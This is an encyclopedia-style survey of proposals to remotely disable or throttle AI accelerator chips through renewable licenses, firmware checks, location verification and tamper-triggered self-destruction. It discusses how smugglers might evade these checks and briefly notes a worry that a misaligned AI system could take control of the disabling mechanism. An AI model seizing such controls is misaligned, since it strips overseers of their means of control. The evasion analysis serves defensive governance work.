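# Remote disabling of AI chips as a self-enforcing sanction

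## What the proposal is and the problem it is meant to solve

Remote disabling of AI chips is a name for several proposals to build an off-switch into the specialized processors that train and run advanced AI systems. A chip would stop working, or run at a reduced level, if its sensors detected tampering or its owner failed to renew permission to use it. Policy researchers worked out the idea in 2024, mostly with chip smuggling and future AI treaties in mind. Part of its appeal is that the sanction would enforce itself. If the owner broke a rule, the mechanism the manufacturer built into the chip would disable it, with no need for a court or a vote.

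### After detection

Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of very powerful AI systems and let inspectors into each other's data centers. One government's inspectors report that someone has opened the casings of a few thousand chips in the other's data centers. That government has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, whether to make an accusation, and what to do if the other side denies it. Trade sanctions would hurt its own exporters. Leaving the agreement would free the other side from any limits it still respects. Doing nothing would have few immediate consequences for it, but the chips would keep running.

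Arms control has faced this difficulty since the first talks on a nuclear test ban. The American strategist Fred Iklé studied it at RAND, a US research organization. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that a violator may well accept the risk of getting caught unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. A year later, he put the point as a question in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, asking what comes after detection.

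Iklé's own answer was gloomy, according to Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He expected the injured country to hold back because it would value its long-term policies more than punishing one violation. He put little trust in world opinion because the public forgets quickly. Some military responses would only restore the situation from before the treaty. These deter weakly because a violator gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than without a treaty if it is caught. Harsher responses would deter more, but the injured country would have to spend more on defense and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

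Forty years later, Roberts found that there were many more institutions for handling violations, but that states were about as reluctant to act. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Some American allies found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. The record includes some success, since the chief US negotiator with North Korea in the 1990s credited sanctions with influencing its leaders. But even in that case, governments had to decide to impose the sanctions and keep them in place.

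### Why chips, and why so many

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Most descend from graphics processors (GPUs). The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which has 80 billion transistors. Training a leading model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data, takes so many operations that developers spread the work over a cluster of chips wired together. A cluster often has more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

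A violator needs chips in bulk, so a safeguard (the hardware and firmware on a chip that enforce a rule about its use) can be worth having even if a skilled laboratory could defeat it on a single chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. High-end data center AI chips are also a small and separate class of goods, so a rule about them could leave out phones and laptops. O'Gara and colleagues report that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A handful of firms design and manufacture nearly all of them, so a feature those firms adopted would reach almost every new one. The other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and finished models) would be harder to control because they are easy to copy, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance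 of Artificial Intelligence*, whereas chips are physical objects.

Governments already exploit this through export controls, which require sellers to get official permission before shipping certain goods abroad. The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later, it tightened them and extended the permission requirement to dozens of countries it suspected of passing chips on to China.

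Once a chip has left the United States, American officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a reseller in the name of a Malaysian shell company, kept them in a nearby data center until inspectors had seen them there, and then sent them to China. The official remedy is to blacklist buyers, but investigators can need years to blacklist a shell company, and a smuggler can set up a new one within days for a few thousand dollars. Even a successful investigation doesn't stop the smuggled chips from working in China.

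### Firmware, signatures and keys

To change that, someone outside the data center needs a way to control the chip itself. The natural place for this control is the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its basic functions before any user's program runs. Many chips already check at start-up that their firmware comes from the manufacturer and halt if it does not.

They do this with digital signatures, and so would nearly every disabling scheme. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but can't use the public key to produce new signatures. If a forger changes a single digit of the message, the check fails.

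A chip that carries only the public key can tell genuine instructions from forged ones, and Petrie stresses that an owner who takes it apart finds no secret worth stealing. The license authority, meaning whoever decides whether a particular chip may keep working, holds the secret signing keys. A chip can also have its own private key and use it to sign statements about its identity and configuration for an outsider to check, which engineers call attestation. Attestation is reliable only if the owner cannot read that key out of the chip.

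### Three ways to switch off a chip

People speak loosely of a "kill switch", but the proposals contain three mechanisms with different triggers.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Does a person decide at the time? | Does cutting the connection protect the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A signed message tells a working chip to shut down | Yes, someone sends the message | Yes |
| License not renewed | The chip's current permission runs out and no new one arrives | Usually, but withholding permission takes no action | No, silence disables the chip |
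| Tamper response | The device's own sensors register physical interference | No | No, the device needs no outside contact |

A stop command, the option most people picture, is the weakest of the three against a determined owner. Petrie notes that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places, and smugglers would keep their chips in those conditions. A stop command also does little about Iklé's difficulty, because somebody still has to send it and answer for having sent it.

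An operating license is a small signed file that lets one particular chip work for a limited time or amount of computation. (It is different from an export license, which is official permission to sell a chip abroad.) *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a sample license that allows a quadrillion clock cycles, roughly a week of continuous running at the speed of current accelerators. After that, the chip halts until it receives a new license. This is a deadman's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving. If a surprise inspection finds chips missing, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for them without knowing where they are.

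People still make the important decisions under this scheme. The authority could let software renew the licenses of customers in good standing, but someone has to take missing chips off the renewal list, and a government under pressure could put them back. If licenses do not renew automatically, however, the chips stop working when a government cannot decide what to do, whereas under a treaty with ordinary sanctions its indecision lets the violator carry on.

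A tamper response takes effect as soon as a device detects tampering, without waiting for a person to decide. It can range from erasing the device's sensitive data to permanently destroying the device. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from tamper evidence, which only leaves a visible trace for a later inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes tamper-proof chips as tamper-evident chips "with enforcement built in", which sums up the proposal. Engineers and regulators still decide how the device responds, but they do so in advance for every future case, including those in which the sensors are wrong.

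A tamper response also covers only a narrow range of offenses. A smuggler who carries chips across a border without opening them does not trigger it, and neither does a company that runs a forbidden training job on untouched hardware. Licenses can address both offenses if somebody notices and withholds renewal. However, licenses are vulnerable to an owner who tries to remove the license check from the chip. A tamper response penalizes that act, so most serious designs combine the two.

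Location verification is often listed alongside remote disabling, but by itself it only gives officials another means of detection. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, which can be enough to show that the chip is not in China. The chip works the same whatever the result. A legislator could order engineers to connect location verification to remote disabling, so that a chip in a forbidden country shuts down, an option O'Gara and colleagues mention.

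### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked the public for technical ways to keep exported chips from being combined to train dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from export controls. Two reports from early 2024 developed the licensing idea. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) focused mainly on smuggling. It proposed operating licenses to deal with owners who had acquired chips in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check, and treated enforcing international agreements as a later application. It suggested that tamper evidence and occasional inspections might be enough at first, with stronger protection in later generations of chips.

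In the other report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND took up the Commerce Department's offer directly. Its title refers to technical solutions that would exempt items from export control, and licensing is one of the mechanisms they proposed. The idea is as much commercial as punitive, because a government may allow the sale of a chip that it can later switch off. Petrie credited both reports when he worked out his firmware version that April, and he added two uses. Stolen chips would soon be worthless to the thief, and regulators could withhold licenses across the board if a new AI system proved to have very dangerous abilities.

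Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, had meanwhile included remote disabling in a general account of how governments can use control over computing power. They thought automation "drastically increases the probability that penalties can be successfully applied". They were also the most wary of the early writers. They called the whole class of mechanisms "highly speculative", warned that hackers or even a misaligned AI system might gain control of the disabling mechanism, and would consider remote disabling only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

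The case for treaties became prominent in August 2024 with the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). It starts from a concern Iklé did not have, that penalties after the fact may be pointless if the violation itself leads to a catastrophe, because nobody may then be in a position to impose them. The memo therefore calls for a safeguard that no one can bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Each country could then trust that its rivals were technically unable to break the rules, perhaps even without human inspections. A longer report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), developed the design for the stated purpose of international governance.

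Disabling an AI chip could prevent harm in two ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. It takes away the means of doing harm, and the prospect of losing an expensive machine might deter the owner from trying. A scheme could achieve one of these effects without the other. The flexHEG memo relies almost entirely on the first, whereas the comparison with sanctions depends on the second.

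By 2026, off-switches were common in plans for AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found kill-switches in four and firmware-based licensing in three. Six of the eight included at least one of the two. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, without designs that a chipmaker could build.

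## Licenses that must be renewed for a chip to keep working

Designers prefer renewable licenses to stop commands because an owner could keep a chip running by blocking a stop command, but cannot forge the license the chip needs to keep working.

### Why silence has to mean stop

The owner controls the building, the power supply and every cable that leads in, and so decides which messages reach the chip. The chip cannot distinguish a stop command that was blocked from one that nobody sent.

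A chip's owner can block any message sent to the chip but can't forge one, because the messages are digitally signed. With a deadman's switch, the signed message is a license the chip needs to keep working, so an owner who blocks it loses the use of the chip. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, describes a time-limited license as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

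Licensing places a continuing burden on honest owners, who must obtain new licenses for as long as they use the chip. Under a stop-command scheme, they might never hear from the authority. But licensing doesn't require a permanent connection, which is why some authors call it "offline licensing". An owner could request licenses by email and carry them into an air-gapped data center (one with no link to outside networks). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, allows for licenses to be delivered on physical media.

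A government could instead build its rules into every chip, so that no authority would have to decide whether to renew each license. The rules would treat all owners alike, but they could respond only to what happens on the device, not to outside evidence such as an inspector's report that a rack is empty.

### A design for chips that already exist

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed the simplest version he could, hoping that a manufacturer could send it to chips already in use within a year. The design needs three fairly common features. The chip must verify its firmware at start-up, block a return to older firmware, and have some memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, although it doesn't specify how much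 of that memory is free.

Each license is a small file with four parts, and the chip checks all of them.

| Part of the license | What the chip checks | What the check guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | It matches the chip's own number | One license serving thousands of chips |
| License number | It is higher than any the chip has used before | An owner using the same license twice |
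| Allowance in clock cycles | It is a reasonable quantity, for instance not negative | Malformed licenses |
| Signature | It fits the rest of the file and the regulator's public key | Licenses that the owner has written |

After start-up, the chip checks its memory for a valid license. If it finds none, it requests one through an error message and does no computing. If it finds one, it records the license number, adds the license's allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the clock runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

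The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware from alteration. The scheme therefore relies on both the regulator's and the manufacturer's private keys, and the theft of either could let chips keep working without the regulator's approval.

Designers could meter many things other than clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. O'Gara and colleagues list arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy among the candidates that the RAND researchers had suggested. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to switch chips on or off, without policing particular uses. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and a disagreement between them could reveal tampering. The result is closer to a limit on running time than on useful work. On a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles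 a second, the 10¹⁵ cycles of his sample license last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip that runs continuously would use about 54 such licenses a year. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than five million, or roughly ten a minute, so software would have to issue nearly all of them.

The chip loses any remaining allowance when it powers down, because preserving the meter reading would require rewritable memory that the owner could not tamper with. The safest way to record used license numbers is to burn microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license used up one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one license every 18 days for five years, and fewer regular renewals if frequent restarts used up some of the licenses. With existing hardware, regulators might therefore have to issue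 longer licenses than they would like.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought this would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Getting the update onto chips already in use may be harder. He suggested that governments could compel owners to install it, or that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those measures would work on a large cloud company, but a smuggler whose chips run older firmware has a strong incentive not to update it. The firmware approach is therefore much better suited to future exports than to chips that have already been smuggled.

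### How long a refusal takes to work

When the authority stops renewing a license, nothing happens at first. The chip goes on using the permission it already has. If *r* is the number of cycles left on the current license, *n* the number of unused licenses in store, *C* the allowance of each and *f* the clock speed, the chip can run for another

(*r* + *nC*) ÷ *f* seconds.

After a renewal is refused, a chip using Petrie's sample license can run for at most 6.8 days if its owner has stored no licenses, and for about half as long on average if the refusal comes at a random moment. Ten stored licenses would raise the maximum to 75 days, and 52 would raise it to almost a year. These figures include only the time the chip is running. The sample license doesn't expire on a calendar date, so an owner who expects trouble could switch the chips off and save the stored licenses for the most important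 work.

Petrie calls this stockpiling. He proposes that regulators issue new licenses only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones. That would limit the stock, but he still wants chips to hold several licenses, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt legitimate work. The reserve also lets a violator keep computing after regulators refuse a new license. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large the allowance should be, noting that smaller ones mean more frequent renewals.

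How much the delay matters depends on the offense. A smuggled chip with a working life of five years loses almost all its value if it stops after a week, but a week may be long enough for a dangerous training run. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that rate, 100,000 of them would complete about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 6.8 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An owner of that many chips, each with a fresh license, could pass that threshold after the authority had refused to issue any more.

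The authority also has to learn of the violation before it can refuse to renew a license. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that if someone diverted a batch of chips, their permission signal "could and would be switched off", and that this would discourage diversion, but this assumes that somebody notices. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already on its way to China. A regulator who believed the replicas were real would have kept renewing the licenses, and the smugglers could have forwarded the license files. They would still have had to keep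 lying to the regulator for as long as they wanted to use the chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker could try to defeat the firmware design by targeting any one of a few components, such as the meter or the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie admits that he can't specify a general defense for the halting mechanism, because the defense depends on how a manufacturer builds the mechanism. He expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

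In 2025, Petrie proposed a stronger design that would build the license check into the chip thousands of times, in small circuits called "security blocks." Each block performs a minor but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data packets left or right, and works only while it has its own allowance.

The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the owner passes it to the license authority. If the authority approves, it signs a license valid for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit and raises its allowance. Each operation then uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops doing its task. Much of the chip may still be running, but its results will be wrong.

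With nonces, the block doesn't need to remember which licenses it has used, because an old license matches only an old number. Owners also can't stockpile licenses to use after a restart. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it to another country, so it arrives with no allowance and needs new licenses there. In the firmware design, by contrast, licenses in the chip's permanent memory would survive the journey. However, a nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so the authority would need some other assurance, perhaps attestation, that a request comes from a chip it means to license.

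The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one the authority has already approved at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. But his stated inputs (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licenses per block per day for five years) give 3.65 trillion licenses and a chance of about 10⁻²⁶. His figure is right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Either chance is negligible as long as the nonces are random, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker manages to bias one.

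The blocks would take up little of the chip. Engineers have built signature-checking circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and a random number generator can add as few as 70 gates. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate blocks in his design without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. He says this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one hole and defenders have to close them all. If an attack had a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding on each block, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding on all of 10,000 blocks would be about one in 22,000.

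Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must get around every block and in another that a majority would be enough. In the example, about ten blocks would typically remain locked. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, so ten locked blocks would not necessarily make the chip unusable. That depends on what those blocks control and whether the attacker can route work around them. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to ensure that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

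The calculation also fails if every block shares a weakness, since an error in the circuit design or a broken signature method could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a permanent counter instead of random numbers, others would use a different form of cryptography, and a few would replace cryptography with a long secret shared with the authority. Unlike the main design, several of these alternatives keep a secret on the chip that an attacker could extract. The kind without cryptography also becomes less secure with use, because each license reveals part of the secret. Petrie estimates that after five years, an attacker could produce a false license with only about a year of guessing.

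His main assumed opponent is a secret, privately run project with a billion dollars and real hardware expertise. Resisting a state that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious goal. The design has not been built. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, a grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also points out that the blocks would be exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary.

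Petrie lists further obstacles. The blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. With about a thousand blocks, each round of requests would send about ten kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, and with ten thousand blocks it would send 160 kilobytes. Operators of air-gapped data centers may not want this data leaving their chips. If the authority licensed every block separately twice a day, it would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second for a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each.

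Getting such chips into use would also take years. CNAS estimated that a simpler arrangement, with one hardened security module per chip, would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work. New chips would then have to replace the old ones, which lack the blocks.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a license can still work in a limited way. The RAND scheme by Kulp and colleagues consists of a license, a meter and a "throttling action", which can be anything from a complete stop to a limit on one function. According to Ansari, the RAND report describes chips that drop to 1 percent of their computing performance when the license runs out.

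Limiting unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal performance would nearly stop large-scale training. To match a licensed cluster of 100,000 chips, a violator would need ten million unlicensed ones, about half of all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. The owner could still have enough capacity to start the machine, diagnose the problem and load a new license.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper by engineers at Princeton University, offers some evidence on how finely a chipmaker could control such a slowdown. The engineers object to shutting down whole chips because this also stops harmless work. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system, in particular the fast memory shared by all its processing units. Shrinking this memory to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to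 80 percent while a language model was reading its input, but had almost no effect while it was writing its answer. Slowing access to the memory eightfold instead cut performance during writing, with almost no effect during reading. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 50 microseconds at 1.7 gigahertz, and the extra circuitry was negligible.

An 80 percent cut leaves twenty times as much performance as the RAND fallback, although some combinations of restrictions cut deeper. The simulations covered the running of finished models, so they provide little evidence about training. The engineers were also guarding against an AI system that misbehaves on its owner's hardware, and they assumed that nobody could alter the chip itself. An operating license has to remain enforceable against an owner who may try to alter the chip.

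RAND's commercial comparison, Intel On Demand, has the same limitation. Customers of this program bought licenses to unlock features of Intel's server processors. The technology site TweakTown described two versions, a one-time activation and a metered plan that charged for use. Only the metered plan resembles a license that needs renewal. Intel locked only extras, mainly accelerators for particular kinds of work, so the processor still worked without a license. The program showed that a chipmaker can put functions behind a license check and sell the result to ordinary businesses, but it did not test whether the check would hold against a well-funded owner with physical access and a strong motive. Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025 and was quietly ending the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

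### Permission that depends on location

A license authority could also make renewal depend on where the chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this "region locking" and compares it with printers that accept only cartridges sold for their own region. The chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would slow the connections between chips until the owner explained why their location couldn't be verified. This would hamper a large cluster more than a single machine.

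*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that determine their own location and automatically shut down or limit themselves in an unauthorized area. But IAPS warns that a device that relies on GPS for its position is cheap to deceive. It is safer for outside servers to time the chip's signed replies and for the license authority to judge the result. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal travels both ways, so if a reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. If the area within that distance contains no forbidden territory, the authority renews the license.

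The deadman's switch strengthens this arrangement. An owner can easily make a chip's location less certain by slowing its replies, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst. If renewal depends on the location measurement, that owner loses the license. Deceptions that make a chip seem closer than it is are more serious. They are possible if the authority has relied on typical internet delays instead of the strict limit set by the speed of light, or if someone has extracted the chip's private key and can use it to reply from another place.

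The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports location verification, says the technique is not a kill switch. But if chips already require licenses, the licensing authority could turn location verification into a kill switch just by changing its renewal rules.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher figure, up to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone, but that is still small compared with the profits of the large chipmakers. However, region locking gives up one of the main conveniences of offline licensing, which is that someone can carry a license into an air-gapped data center on a memory stick. Chips in such a data center can't answer a timed challenge from outside, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the timing method works only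 after the owner has installed the chips and connected them to a network. The authority would have to refuse such sites or send inspectors. If it exempted them, smugglers would have good reason to claim that their chips were air-gapped too.

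## Chips that disable themselves when they detect tampering

A license restricts a chip's owner only while the circuits that check it are intact, and the tamper response is meant to protect those circuits. Sensors in a casing around the chip detect intrusion, and a small circuit triggers the response if their readings fall outside preset limits. This must all happen before the attacker can disconnect the mechanism.

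### What the sensors measure

Manufacturers have used sealed, sensor-lined casings for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, the small computers that banks and others use to store secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such a casing could detect a hole. A circuit can measure the electrical resistance of a mesh of conductors in the walls, or the capacitance (the ability to hold charge) of a conductor that winds back and forth through them. Cutting a conductor changes the reading. Another method fills the casing with radio waves and checks whether their reflections still match a stored pattern. The radio prototype cited in the paper has been tested only with metal probes.

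Some attacks don't require making a hole, so additional sensors can measure radiation, laser light, irregularities in the supply voltage, and temperature, including how fast it changes. Petrie and Aarne would spread the sensors out and let each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat them all at a single point. However, each extra sensor could also trigger the response when no one has tampered with the chip.

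Engineers also have to set the limits beyond which a sensor reading counts as tampering, and a reading can cross them even if nobody has touched the device. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) cites a commercial key-storage module from HP that registers a tamper event whenever its temperature leaves the range from −20 to 100 °C. Storing one in an unheated warehouse during a hard winter could trigger it.

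### How much the response destroys

The possible responses differ mainly in what they leave the owner with.

| Response | What happens to the device | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | The casing or a camera records the intrusion | A working chip, at least until an inspector comes |
| Key erasure | The device deletes its private keys and confidential data | Intact circuits that can no longer prove their identity |
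| Baseline mode | The chip falls back to restricted operation | A chip that is slower or works only in small clusters |
| Permanent disablement | Fuses, high voltage or heat ruin essential circuits | Scrap |

Tamper evidence is the easiest kind of tamper protection to build. Petrie and Aarne think that engineers could adapt seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring to AI data centers within one to three years, without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but would find it hard to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data center's chips. The more serious limitation is that tamper evidence only deters owners who mind being caught. It would not deter a government that has decided to break a treaty openly, and Petrie and Aarne conclude that a credible promise about future use requires a device that disables itself.

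Erasing keys, called zeroization, is already standard practice in key-storage modules. It is also entering guidance for AI data centers, mainly to prevent theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires comprehensive tamper protection for accelerators that handle protected weights, and zeroization is one of the responses it allows. The protection has to cover the computing cores as well as the key storage, because a chip has to decrypt data to compute with it.

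Zeroization can also disable a chip indirectly. Petrie and Aarne propose a scheme for linking chips into a cluster in which each device encrypts the key to its data stream so that only approved recipients can recover it, using their own private keys. A chip that has erased its private key can't read what the others send, so it can't function in a cluster of compliant chips even though its arithmetic circuits still work. It also can't sign the attestation that a license authority may require before renewing its license.

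This exclusion works only while something still checks the chip's identity. An attacker who has removed the license check and wired tampered chips to one another does not need attestation. The tamper response could therefore erase something the chip needs to run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing its start-up key or the calibration constants for its connections to other hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a makeshift version for early systems, which would wipe the memory that holds the start-up code.

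But information that a chip has lost may still exist elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the erased key was protecting the firmware, an attacker could revive every device with one readable copy of that firmware, which a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak. Constants that differ from chip to chip would be safer, since a leaked set would revive only one device, although a capable attacker might measure them again.

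The flexHEG reports propose baseline mode for owners who reject a new set of rules. In the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, such an owner could always go back to a permanently approved set, which might only limit the size of clusters. Baseline mode's weakness as a middle step in responding to tampering is that the safeguard has to enforce the restriction just when someone may be about to take control of it. It might suit ambiguous readings, such as a temperature slightly out of range, but designers would still have to set the limit low enough to matter and high enough for the chip to be useful. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the owner's cooperation.

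For permanent disablement, Petrie and colleagues first considered one-time programmable memory, whose bits can change once and never change back. Designers would scatter thousands or millions of these bits across the chip and design components such as multipliers to stop working once a nearby bit changes. One suitable type of bit is the antifuse, a gap in a circuit that becomes a permanent connection when a high voltage is applied across it. Capacitors beside the chip would store the necessary energy, so cutting the power would not stop the chip from disabling itself. The 2024 report left open whether an attacker with automated equipment could repair antifuses in large numbers.

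Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design from the start, but two cruder methods could be added later. Larger capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical components, or the manufacturer could coat the chip with nanothermite, a thin reactive layer that burns intensely when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Burning a chip makes it obvious that the chip no longer works and makes it harder to reverse-engineer. However, the coating makes chips harder to manufacture, and data center operators may object to having thousands of chips in their racks that can ignite.

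### The flexHEG design and its two ways of stopping a chip

A flexHEG device contains an AI chip, all of the chip's memory and a much smaller computer called the guarantee processor, inside one secure enclosure. In the version Petrie and Aarne favor, all data going to or from the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can therefore check a job against the rules and stop it, for example when a training run exceeds a permitted number of operations. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it can spot-check the AI chip's reports about itself.

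The rules are software, and governments could change them. An update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties. A device that went too long without an update, perhaps three months, would block its AI chip. The block would not damage the chip, and a valid update would lift it.

The tamper response can permanently damage a chip, so the designers keep it out of the guarantee processor's control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the sensors and the response in a self-contained system that nobody could trigger remotely. The guarantee processor accepts new software from outside, so if it could also blow the fuses, anyone who stole enough signing keys or found a serious bug could destroy a country's AI chips with one update. With the two systems separate, the same attacker could still stop the chips from working but could not permanently damage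 them.

Because of the separation, the authorities cannot destroy chips they know to be stolen and have to wait for the licenses to run out. The separation also prevents only direct remote triggering of the tamper response. The sensors still respond to temperature and voltage, so someone who controls a data center's cooling or power systems might be able to set them off.

If the guarantee processor is a separate component, outsiders could audit it without seeing the AI chip's secret design, and manufacturers could reuse it with different chips. But a smuggler who intercepts AI chips before the factory adds the guarantee processor would get unrestricted hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that each AI chip works only with its own guarantee processor.

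Engineers have built little of this so far. The 2024 report mentions a prototype made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The roadmap that Petrie and Aarne published the next year begins with a tamper-evident enclosure and would cost $10 million to $100 million to carry out. They gave tamper resistance a lower priority because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect their model weights. If the hardware has to be part of the AI chip itself, they estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts. This slower timeline would apply to antifuses spread through the chip.

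### Protecting a chip that is switched off

Active sensors need electricity even while the chip is being shipped or stored, so the flexHEG designs include a battery. In the 2024 version, losing battery power triggers the tamper response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down and then open the casing. But a flat battery would also destroy an honest owner's chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a large battery outside the protected area and smaller ones inside it, leaving enough time to replace the large one. Garb and colleagues add that batteries shorten a device's working life and make it more sensitive to its surroundings.

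The alternative is a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which turns small random manufacturing variations into a secret key. Garb and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, studied a foil envelope 0.3 millimeters thick that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper tracks each, which cross at 256 points. The device compares the capacitances at these points to obtain 128 values that differ unpredictably from one envelope to the next. It measures these values each time it starts up, computes a key from them and uses it to unlock all its other secrets.

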